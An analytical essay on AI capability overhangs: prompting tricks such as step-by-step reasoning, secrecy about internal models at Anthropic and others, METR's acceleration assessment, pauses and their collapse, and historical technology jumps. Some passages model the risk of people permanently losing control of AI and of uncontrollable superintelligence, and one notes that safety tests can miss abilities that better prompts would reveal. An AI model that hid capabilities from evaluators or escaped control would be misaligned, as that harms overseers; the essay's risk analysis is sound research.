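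GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic when OpenAI released it. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* reports that in July 2020 early users, including players of the GPT-3 text adventure game AI Dungeon, often got correct answers by writing a fictional conversation in which a character worked through the sum step by step. One person who tried this wrote in the forum thread *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* that suitable prompts were hard to find and that they had almost given up several times. Several academic groups later rediscovered the method.

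Gwern's explanation is that these models have no working memory apart from the text they have written. A model that answers immediately has to do the whole calculation in a single pass. If it writes out each step, it can use earlier results in later steps. Models didn't do this unprompted, perhaps because people seldom show their working in ordinary text.

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues tested an improved version of GPT-3 on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. Adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer raised the model's score from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%.

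The wording mattered a lot. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5% on MultiArith, while an irrelevant remark about a good restaurant gave 17.5%. Later that year, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) used an automatic search to find a better sentence, which raised the scores to 82.0% and 43.0%. The first sentence had therefore already produced most of the gain available from a general instruction of this kind.

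Much of the improvement needed newer models, so people did not overlook all of it for the nearly two years between July 2020 and May 2022. The same sentence raised the original GPT-3's score on MultiArith only from 3.3% to 19.0%. Worked examples raised it to 44.3% when they showed each step and to 8.1% when they gave only the answers. The 2020 model therefore had substantial unused ability, but less than the headline result suggests. The smaller versions of GPT-3 gained almost nothing from either method.

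The best available score also rose less than this one model's score. On GSM8K, a specially trained version of GPT-3, with a second model checking its answers, had already reached 55%. PaLM reached 57% with step-by-step examples, and 74% when researchers also sampled many answers and took the most common one. The added sentence slightly lowered the score on a test of common sense.

Within about two months of GPT-3's announcement, players of a game had found that it could work through problems step by step. The first reasoning models came more than four years later, in September 2024. Developers did not waste all of that time, since reinforcement learning needed capable models to start from, and Gwern reports that by 2023 developers routinely trained models on step-by-step text.

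Unused ability of this kind is the easiest to release suddenly, because everybody with access to the model can try a new prompt on the day they read about it. It is also hard to rule out because, as Gwern puts it, "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence". If a model doesn't show an ability in a safety test, the testers may just have prompted it badly.

### Suitcases, baseball bats and electric cars

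Two of Byrnes's examples of overlooked inventions, the wheeled suitcase and the torpedo bat, needed no new science, so people could probably have made them decades earlier.

Wheeled suitcases are a poor analogy for AI. They became much more useful when millions of people started flying and had to carry their own luggage through long airport terminals. Suitcase makers could have added wheels much earlier, but fewer customers would have paid for them. Similarly, a transformer invented in 1990 would have achieved little on the computers of the time, so little capacity would have gone unused however long people ignored it.

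The torpedo bat is more relevant. Its designers moved some of the wood from the end of the bat to the part where a batter most often hits the ball. Bat makers could have done this long ago, in a sport whose richest teams pay their players hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But the benefit is probably modest and differs between batters, so it would be hard to distinguish from the normal variation in a batter's results over a season. The bat is therefore good evidence that a rich industry can miss a small improvement, but a large one should be harder to miss once somebody tries it.

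A commenter on Jones's post suggested electric cars as a comparison. Traditional car makers could have decided at any time in the previous 15 years that electric cars were the future, but their reluctance to act made them slow to switch. This resembles Google's position more closely, because the idea was public, the potential reward was huge and the companies already had a profitable business to protect.

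In AI, people overlooked the simple trick of telling a model to work step by step. Researchers took about two years to publish a careful measurement of its effect, and Google took about five years to make full use of the transformer. These delays are much shorter than the suitcase's, but AI changes so quickly that even two years can leave a lot of capacity unused.

### Whether the delays have become shorter

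Investors now watch AI much more closely. In June 2026, Shazeer and a Nobel laureate left Google DeepMind within 48 hours of each other, and Fortune reports that Google's shares fell more than 5% the following Monday. If the company was still worth about $4 trillion, as it was in December 2025, a 5% fall would be a loss of $200 billion, more than 10,000 times what GPT-3 cost.

Far more money is also available to spend. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements increasingly come from work done after initial training, which developers can apply to models they already have.

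Companies have taken up at least one important method much faster than they took up scaling. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview, and Anthropic followed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. After GPT-3, DeepMind took 19 months to publish a somewhat larger model. The comparison favours the recent cases, because reasoning training was cheap at first, whereas a successor to GPT-3 needed a bigger training run. Anthropic also seems to have needed about another year to get the full benefit of the method.

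Close attention from investors helps an idea that nobody has tested at scale much less than one that has already been demonstrated. The transformer paper came out in 2017, when Google was already one of the most closely watched companies in the world, but its investors did not press it to build a model like GPT-3. A fall in the share price when famous researchers leave shows that investors value people with a record of success, but it doesn't show that they could recognise the next important method.

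Brin told Stanford eCorner that when he was a student, new ideas took decades to become commercially valuable. Leading companies now do much more fundamental research themselves, and he expects them to scale up a promising idea much faster than a university could. But he thinks they may still avoid work that needs a decade of pure research. If an important method requires that kind of work, the money now going into AI may do little to speed its development.

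A delay before the demonstration makes a jump larger by letting slack build up, while a delay after it makes the jump smaller by spreading the release over a longer time. Suppose an idle input improves by 5 ECI points a year and nobody demonstrates its value for three years, which leaves 15 points of slack. If developers then take three years to use it all, as they might have in 2020, the largest surprise in any one quarter is 1.25 points. If they take six months, it is 7.5 points. To keep the surprise at 1.25 points, the delay before the demonstration would also have to fall from three years to six months.

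## Secrecy about capabilities and methods

A developer that recognises the value of unused capacity may keep that to itself. Its steady progress can look like a jump to outsiders if it hides a finished model. If it hides a method, rivals can't apply it to their own chips, and one company may put most of the unused capacity to use alone.

### Hidden models

Suppose a company's best internal model is always four months ahead of its best public one. Outsiders see the company's progress four months late, but at the right speed and in steps of the usual size. They see a jump only if the company suddenly reveals everything it has:

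apparent jump = internal rate of progress × delay

At 15 ECI points a year, a four-month delay hides 5 points of progress. If internal progress doubles to 30 points a year, the same delay hides 10. Employees who used each version as it appeared would have seen no jump.

Rivals limit this effect, because outsiders judge the frontier by the best model they can use from any company. Anthropic's staff already had Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, when the company polled them about it. The public got Claude Fable 5, from the same class of models, on 9 June. That is a delay of at least ten weeks, or 3 points of progress at 15 points a year. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was already on sale, so Fable 5 raised the public record by only one point. The surprise would be larger if all the leading companies held back their models at once.

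Outsiders sometimes see what an unreleased model can do before they can use it. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes two assumptions that computer scientists had long used to argue that much faster algorithms for certain problems do not exist. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. A month later the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on certain problems. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the startup's system ran a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day.

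Neither proof shows how far ahead the hidden models were. To find out, someone would have to give the same problems to the best public models of the time, with the same computing power and supporting software.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

METR got an unusually close look at Anthropic's unreleased models in the autumn of 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time evaluators spent more than eleven weeks at the company and conducted about fifteen interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models themselves. The team could date a model that Anthropic never released by the day most employees got access to it.

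Secrecy can also make a real acceleration look like a one-off step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step at Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. Adding the internal models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's released models, up to Mythos 5.1, had fitted a lasting step better than a slope of 29 points a year, but the unreleased models move the evidence back towards the slope.

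The figure of 1.9 is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that this covers only the error in individual models' scores. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

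METR was more confident in ruling out one possible cause, faster growth in training compute, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). So the extra progress did not come from Anthropic suddenly using a stock of idle chips for training. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Even at twice the old rate, the progress is fast catch-up rather than a jump, because employees saw a series of intermediate models.

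Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its evaluators had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations.

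Anthropic's reports show how secrecy can delay a warning. The public version of its August risk report described AI's boost to research as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that a private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. By METR's calculation, one indicator in that version implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but says they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this assessment on 5 November, 16 weeks after the July date.

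Anthropic also has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it might meet this threshold imminently. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's public report that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

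### Hidden methods

Anthropic has been more secretive about how it makes progress than about how fast it progresses. It told some external reviewers more about the advance behind Mythos Preview but withheld the details from the public as "research-sensitive", according to a passage quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*. When a UK parliamentary committee asked for METR's unredacted report, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused because the missing details "could accelerate other AI developers" (White, 2026). White accepted that withholding them makes METR's work hard to verify.

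If that reason is correct, rivals have capacity they could use as soon as they learned how. The refusal is weak evidence of how much capacity they have, because a company would want to protect its commercial secrets even if each were worth little.

One developer can release this slack alone only if the secret outlasts the release. Suppose the release takes a time τ at an even pace, and rivals learn the method after a time L and then use it equally fast. Then

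holder's largest lead = s × (the smaller of 1 and L/τ)

With 10 points of slack, the leads in ECI points are:

| Time the release takes | Secret lasts 2 months | Secret lasts 4 months | Secret lasts 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 months | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 12 months | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 24 months | 0.8 | 1.7 | 5 |

The public may also see the gain in larger steps, because it appears only in one company's models and rivals no longer release models with capabilities in between.

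The holder also needs enough computing power. If the gain grows with the logarithm of compute, and full use of a method takes 1,000 times as much compute as the first successful experiment, a developer that can afford only 30 times as much gets about half the benefit. To get the rest, it has to raise money or find a partner, which usually means telling someone why the method is worth funding. This would matter much less in Byrnes's scenario, where a small team needs only a few chips.

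According to the market argument, slightly worse systems should be visible because somebody sells them. But a company can now profit from a model without selling it, by using it for its own research. Brinsa warns that such a model may help build its successor while the public still knows only the previous generation. Keeping the best model private is expensive, though, because the company gives up income that could buy more chips and may lose customers to a rival with a better public model.

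### How long secrets last

OpenAI did not publish the training method behind its first reasoning models, but that did not protect its lead for long. It released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. The full version of o1 had been out for less than seven weeks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also puts R1 130 days behind, by counting back to the first public closed model with an equal score. (An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run.)

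R1 caught up quickly because DeepSeek already had a suitable model to build it on, DeepSeek V3, released only a month earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* places V3 at 9.8 months behind the closed frontier. Learning to train a reasoning model seems to have cut DeepSeek's lag by more than half within weeks, though the comparison is rough because the lags for V3 and R1 come from different indexes.

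The lag was similar or shorter in late 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best open-weight model on 3 December, when Raschka put it 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. It had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, and counting to that date reduces the lag to 52 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release.

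Other measurements suggest that catching up takes longer. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, with a gap of 8 ECI points. At its usual pace of 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests, so they match a rival's scores on those tests before they match its abilities.

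All these lags are measured from the date the public could first use the closed model. Ergo's score matches Fable 5's, for example, but Anthropic had given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview 63 days before it released Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, Ergo's lag was nearly eight months. It would be longer if measured from the day Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview.

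The time a rival takes to match a score is also an imperfect measure of how long a secret lasts. The rival may reach the same score with a different method, or by training its model on the stronger model's answers. A rival may also learn the basic method quickly but take much longer to use it well, as Anthropic may have done with large-scale reinforcement learning.

Four months was too short for OpenAI to use up the overhang in the reasoning method by itself. Developers were still scaling up this kind of training long after R1 appeared. A four-month secret would keep most of the gain for its holder only if the gain could be realized within a few months, which is possible when the holder already has the chips and the method works on existing models.

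Employees also spread methods when they change jobs. Several people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI soon afterwards and founded Anthropic. Companies can forbid departing staff to take documents, but researchers still remember which experiments worked and which failed.

Rivals can also find a method independently. If each of four rivals has a 10% chance of finding it in any month, the secret has a 28% chance of lasting three months and an 8% chance of lasting six. If each rival's monthly chance is only 2%, the secret has a 62% chance of lasting six months. Selling a product based on the method, rather than using it only internally, makes discovery more likely, because rivals learn that something works and can study the results.

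A few large secrets matter more for jumps than many small ones. Anthropic thinks paradigm-shifting ideas such as the transformer come years apart, with mostly incremental progress in between. A company's lead may therefore consist of hundreds of small improvements. Rivals would struggle to copy all of these quickly, but they have probably found many of them already, or others that work as well.

### Whether secrecy slows progress

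Secrecy can give one developer a sudden lead but slow the whole industry. Suppose five developers each find improvements worth 3 points a year, with no overlap. Each developer gains 15 points a year if they all publish everything, but only 3 if they all keep everything secret and nobody copies.

If instead they copy one another after four months, all five still progress at 15 points a year. Each lacks only the last four months of its rivals' discoveries, which are worth 4 points. Short-lived secrets therefore put everyone slightly behind without lowering the long-run rate, as long as researchers don't need the newest results to find the next ones. If they do, each delay also postpones the discoveries that depend on those results.

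Google published the transformer design, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-1. If Google had kept the design secret, OpenAI would have had to find something similar first, and the transformer might have stayed underused for longer. That could have slowed progress at first and left a larger overhang for somebody to exploit later.

Secrecy that lasts for years can create a similar stock across a whole industry. In the example without copying, each developer gains 6 points in two years but makes no use of the 24 points its four rivals gain in total. A merger, a large leak or a government order to pool research could make all 24 available at once. If half of them duplicated what the developer already had, the remaining 12 would still be twice the largest gain between record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026. The speed of the jump would then depend on how long the developers took to combine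 their methods and train a model with them.

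## Pauses that let unused capacity build up

A government can also let unused capacity build up by stopping companies from training stronger models. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, the first model trained afterward could draw on several years of progress at once.

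*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists the buildup of unused capacity among more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Progress after the pause might be explosive, and people would have had no chance to get used to weaker systems. In the most extreme case, the pause would last until superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, where nobody could control it. Under Redwood Research's estimates, effective compute gets about six times cheaper each year, so a billion-dollar training run would cost $1,000 after seven or eight years. If only hardware improved, the same drop in cost would take 46 years.

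The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, shares the concern. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes the chips that an international agreement would keep out of AI development as "dry tinder" that could fuel a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolved.

Others have used the same worry to argue against slowing down at all. According to *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited overhang in 2023 as a reason to move quickly, then rushed to build far more computing hardware. The extra chips would make any later overhang larger.

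### How much slack a pause would create

The size of the overhang depends on what keeps improving. The table shows a two-year halt, using Redwood Research's growth rates and counting each 16-fold rise in effective compute as 15 ECI points:

| What keeps growing during the halt | Growth in two years | Slack, ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.8-fold | 3 |
| Computing power per dollar and spending on chips | 12-fold | 14 |
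| Both of these and algorithms | 250-fold | 30 |

Developers could return to the old trend only in the last case. If companies stopped buying extra chips and researchers moved to other fields, the slack would be about 3 points, too little to stand out from ordinary scatter.

A jump would also require the halt to end completely and at once, and money and staff to return quickly.

### Technologies that stopped and restarted

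In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), the researcher Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries, mostly on costs and production, and from AI Impacts' case studies of abrupt progress. He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found that pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

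The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to military production. Apart from a new record in 1947, there was little progress until 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of very rapid progress brought speeds close to the old trend line before progress stalled again.

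This case shows that an idle input can produce a burst of progress, but the burst came late and never quite made up for the stall. The war accounts for only six years of that stall. For most of the rest, record-breakers lacked access to jet engines. The field was also small, since even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. Heninger suggests someone might have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more, which would have made progress smoother.

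Heninger's other cases fit less well. Fibre optics and particle accelerators both stalled and then grew rapidly, but technical difficulties caused the stalls. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industry in general became more efficient. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though he could not find comparable prices.

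He offers three explanations for finding so little:

- **Bans seldom end completely.** In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar replaced the halt with strict guidelines the next year, and the rules are still tighter than before 1974.
- **Money and people leave.** A ban tells investors that a technology may not be the next big thing. Investors might return soon after it ended, but researchers who had changed careers would take longer.
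- **The input may stop improving.** Racing cars use a negligible share of the world's jet engines, so a pause in racing did not slow engine development. AI companies are among the largest buyers of advanced chips, and a pause in AI could reduce the money available for better ones.

Heninger concludes that AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower rate after a pause. His search is good evidence that clean pauses followed by rapid growth are rare, but weaker evidence about what would follow a clean pause in AI, because few of his graphs cover a comparable ban that later ended.

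The third explanation may also fit AI less well than it did in 2023. Companies could keep earning money from existing models during a pause on training. A podcast summary by Reed describes a "product overhang", in which people could spend years learning to use current models better even if training stopped. Customers would then keep paying for computing power, and chipmakers would keep improving their products. Many of those chips could switch to training when the pause ended.

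### The naval treaty

A commenter on Heninger's study proposed a counterexample. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the great powers almost stopped building battleships, while aircraft kept improving. The treaty system ended in 1936. By the commenter's count, the number of US aircraft carriers grew more than eightfold in about four years, from 7.3 at the start of the Second World War to 61.2 in 1945, with each small escort carrier counted as 0.3 of a full-sized one.

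Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies, which seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for none of the other great powers. A naval history blogger then convinced him that the data were unreliable, and in places wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger added that a navy's size depends mostly on how much of its income a country chooses to spend on ships. The blogger similarly said that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war.

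This answer is mostly convincing. Wartime spending would have produced a surge in shipbuilding with or without a treaty. But better aircraft made each new carrier more powerful, so part of the increase in fighting strength came from an input that had improved while the treaty limited ships.

The treaty also led American designers to find ways to get more performance from ships within the weight limits. AI researchers might respond to a limit on computing power by making their algorithms more efficient.

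### Algorithms discovered with little computing power

To see how far algorithms could advance during a pause, Barnett asked how many of the 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 would have been possible under a cap on computing power. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of the 2019 model GPT-2, and more under looser caps. The experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 calculations on a machine with eight chips, or 1/500,000 of the estimated total for training GPT-4.

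Nine of the 36 needed almost no calculation to check, because they were faster ways of computing the same result. Some still needed many chips, since researchers had to confirm that they worked on a large system. Barnett concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Researchers could therefore build up a stock of better algorithms during a halt to large training runs, but the tally probably overstates how many of them they could use at once. It gives a small improvement the same weight as the transformer and covers only pretraining. If the hardware needs of new research keep growing at the same rate, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100 chips. Full-scale tests would also have to wait until the pause ended, so developers would then have a long list of promising ideas, some of which would fail.

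*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives more reason for caution. It uses nearly the same rule for research as Whitfill and Wu, but its only input is the computing power available for experiments, E. If E stays fixed and past discoveries make new ones neither easier nor harder to find, algorithmic efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year. If efficiency is initially growing at Redwood Research's rate of 4.5-fold a year, algorithms would become about 4 times as efficient in two years, instead of 20 times. The slack from algorithms would then be about 7 or 8 ECI points instead of 16.

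The rules of the pause would determine E. A ban on only large training runs could free chips for small experiments and speed up algorithmic research. The AI Futures Project proposes a stricter version that would require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Even then, it expects people to keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile training data.

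### When faster progress afterwards adds risk

A faster restart is not always more dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The starting figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project, in which this takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI. Computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. For a model with capability F,

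danger per month = (h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger of having such a model at all, which lasts as long as people keep it. The second is the danger of moving to a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. The monthly dangers add up to H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Suppose a company pauses for 12 months at the start, its safety research achieves nothing, and its computing power quadruples in that time. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power in this model, so the company resumes at twice its old pace. It finishes only 5.2 months later than it would have without the pause. Capability catches up quickly but doesn't jump, since the second half of the capability range still takes about 2.1 months, compared with 2.9 without the pause.

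The pause adds 0.028 to H because the company keeps the first model for an extra year. Moving faster afterwards subtracts 0.201, because the company spends less time with each of the more dangerous models that follow. The probability of catastrophe therefore falls from 75% to about 70%. If the pause comes later, the company spends the extra year with a more dangerous model, while the reduction from moving faster hardly changes. A pause that starts 12.8 months in leaves the risk unchanged, and one that starts later raises it.

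This result depends on the danger of each step being proportional to speed. If progress doubles in speed, that part of the monthly danger also doubles but lasts half as long, so the total stays the same. Gan accepts that fast catch-up could add risk if danger rose more steeply than speed. For example, if danger rose with the square of speed, and full-speed development still carried a 75% risk, the faster steps would add 0.29 in Gan's equations, and the early pause would raise the risk to about 78%.

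Nobody has measured how danger depends on speed, so the figure of 12.8 months has little value as a forecast. Gan also assumes that computing power grows as fast during a pause as it would without one, which Heninger doubts.

### Why slack makes an agreement harder to keep

Unused capacity can also bring a pause to an early end. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers two rival countries, one six months behind the other. The follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. But if both countries pause and keep adding chips, a follower that secretly restarts after one year can catch up in 8.6 months, or in 5.7 months if it restarts after two years.

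The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and respond, so the countries need more intensive monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, monitoring must be able to detect a secret programme at a rate of at least 0.383 ÷ w per month, where w is the number of months available. Above a rate of 0.0556, it would cost each country more than it gains from cooperating. The agreement therefore works only while w is at least

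0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.9 months

which is true for the first 18.9 months. If the countries also commit to equal, verified safety research, the limit moves to 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to 31.8, and doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

These dates depend on assumed values for winning, surviving and inspecting a rival. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused rival would be decisive, although in the model the leader could still reach the most advanced AI first. The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. As unused chips build up, each country has more to gain by breaking the agreement, and if one does, both have a reason to use their chips immediately. The agreement would then end suddenly, which is the kind of ending most likely to cause a jump.

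The problem is most serious for long pauses. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart five years later. Their five-year pause is nearly twice as long as the 31.8 months in Gan's example. A pause by a single leading company would build up much less unused capacity because, as Bostrom notes, it ends when a competitor catches up.

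### Ending a pause at once or in stages

If companies kept buying chips during a two-year pause, a developer could use all 14 ECI points of slack in one new model. If regulators instead released the chips evenly over two years, the extra gain in any quarter would be less than 2 points.

If a pause ends suddenly, many developers could also begin large training runs in the same month and finish at about the same time, leaving few intermediate models to test. According to the summary *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord warns that a moratorium could leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it lifts.

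Gan describes a slower restart. After a year's pause, a company has four times as much computing power. It can follow its original path, a year late, by giving one-eighth of that power to making models more capable, instead of the half it would have used before. The table compares this with a return to the full share after a 12-month pause:

| Assumptions | Risk with full-speed restart | Risk with paced restart |
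|---|---|---|
| Safety research works as well as Gan assumes | 20% | 15% |
| Safety research achieves nothing | 70% | 76% |
| Safety research achieves nothing, and danger rises with the square of speed | 78% | 76% |

The first row contains Gan's results, though the pause before the full-speed restart begins six weeks later. The 70% is also Gan's, and the other figures follow from the same equations. A paced restart gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous models arrive, so the case for it depends on what they can do with that time. If their research achieves nothing, the extra months only prolong the danger, unless speed itself is especially harmful.

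For a pause in one country, the AI Futures Project suggests starting with a complete halt as a stopgap. Companies could then resume some development but would have to use, for example, 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. Alternatively, they could be barred from using models less than nine months old to help with AI research. Eventually, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would cap it at around 1% a month.

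Under such rules, developers would use some of their new capacity as it arrived, and the public would see intermediate models. But the chips that served customers would still be available for training if a government suddenly dropped the rules. The AI Futures Project worries less about this risk for a pause in one country, which it thinks could last only about a year before China caught up.

Plan A tries to limit how much unused capacity builds up. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, report that countries would use tradable limits on computing power to cap its growth at one doubling a year. At that rate, computing power would increase 32-fold in a five-year pause, compared with about 1,000-fold at the rate in Gan's model. Rodriguez and Cox also note that the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody had learned to make AI reliably safe, and every extra year would add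 to the unused capacity.

The plan's last safeguard is to destroy the new chips if the agreement fails. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that each country could control kill switches in the other's new data centres. The countries could also build the data centres abroad, with American sites in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. This would remove most of the hardware overhang if the switches worked and governments were willing to use them.

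Plan A would require developers to publish all their AI research, which would prevent any one country from building up a secret lead in methods. But if the agreement collapsed, the better algorithms would still be available, and every country could apply them at once to the chips it had left.

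## How often other technologies have jumped

Heninger found few technologies that stopped under a ban and then caught up suddenly. He drew on a wider investigation by AI Impacts, which looked for jumps from any cause and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once.

### How AI Impacts chose its trends

According to AI Impacts, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward on their website and searching for pictures of steep graphs. They then looked for measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that was easy to find. They excluded measures contrived to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street. They have not examined, or have not finished examining, about fifty of the suggestions.

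To find the earlier rate of progress, they picked a stretch of the record that looked like a single trend and averaged the progress between its first and last points. When progress sped up, they started a new trend only after two fast records in a row, so one change of pace could count as two jumps.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had a robust jump of at least a century. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that produced these large robust jumps and five that produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 events occurred in trends too short or uneven for the jump to be clear.

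Twelve out of 38 is 32%, but the share of all technologies that jump is probably lower, because people suggested these cases after remembering them as abrupt, and the researchers kept the most promising ones. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper limit for similar technologies. Even in this sample, large robust jumps accounted for only 14% of the progress in an average trend.

### The ten largest jumps

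Most of the ten events had more than one cause, and some of the causes are guesses. A rough sorting by main cause looks like this:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Unusually large project |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Unusually large project |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Message speed | 2,085 | Threshold |
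| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 | Message speed | 1,335 | Threshold |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Unusually large project |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 | Threshold, with unused capacity behind it |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | Unusually large project |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram | About 7,000 | New physical principle |
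| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 | Threshold, with unused capacity behind it |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | New kind of material |

The first nonstop Atlantic flight is the clearest example of an overhang being released. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Grace points out that if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes could not fly that far without stopping until 1919, and by then they were around four times as fast as the best liner. Their speed had improved for 16 years while their limited range kept them from making the crossing. A slightly worse plane had crossed with stops a few weeks earlier, but it took more than ten days, which was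 slower than a ship.

Missiles had a stricter threshold. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. On a flat Earth without air,

greatest range in metres = (speed in metres per second)² ÷ 9.8

A rocket therefore needs a speed of about 5,400 metres per second, or more than 10,000 knots, to cross 3,000 km. The fastest plane in AI Impacts' record of crossings had flown at 288 knots. Even if rockets improved gradually, the first one to cross an ocean had to be far faster than any plane. Grace notes that anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

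The large projects also used idle capacity, but it had often been idle because using it was a bad idea. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* reports that nobody built a longer ship until 1899. The Paris Gun shot shells 25 miles into the air, but the shells were small and the barrel needed frequent replacement. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time without being worth building.

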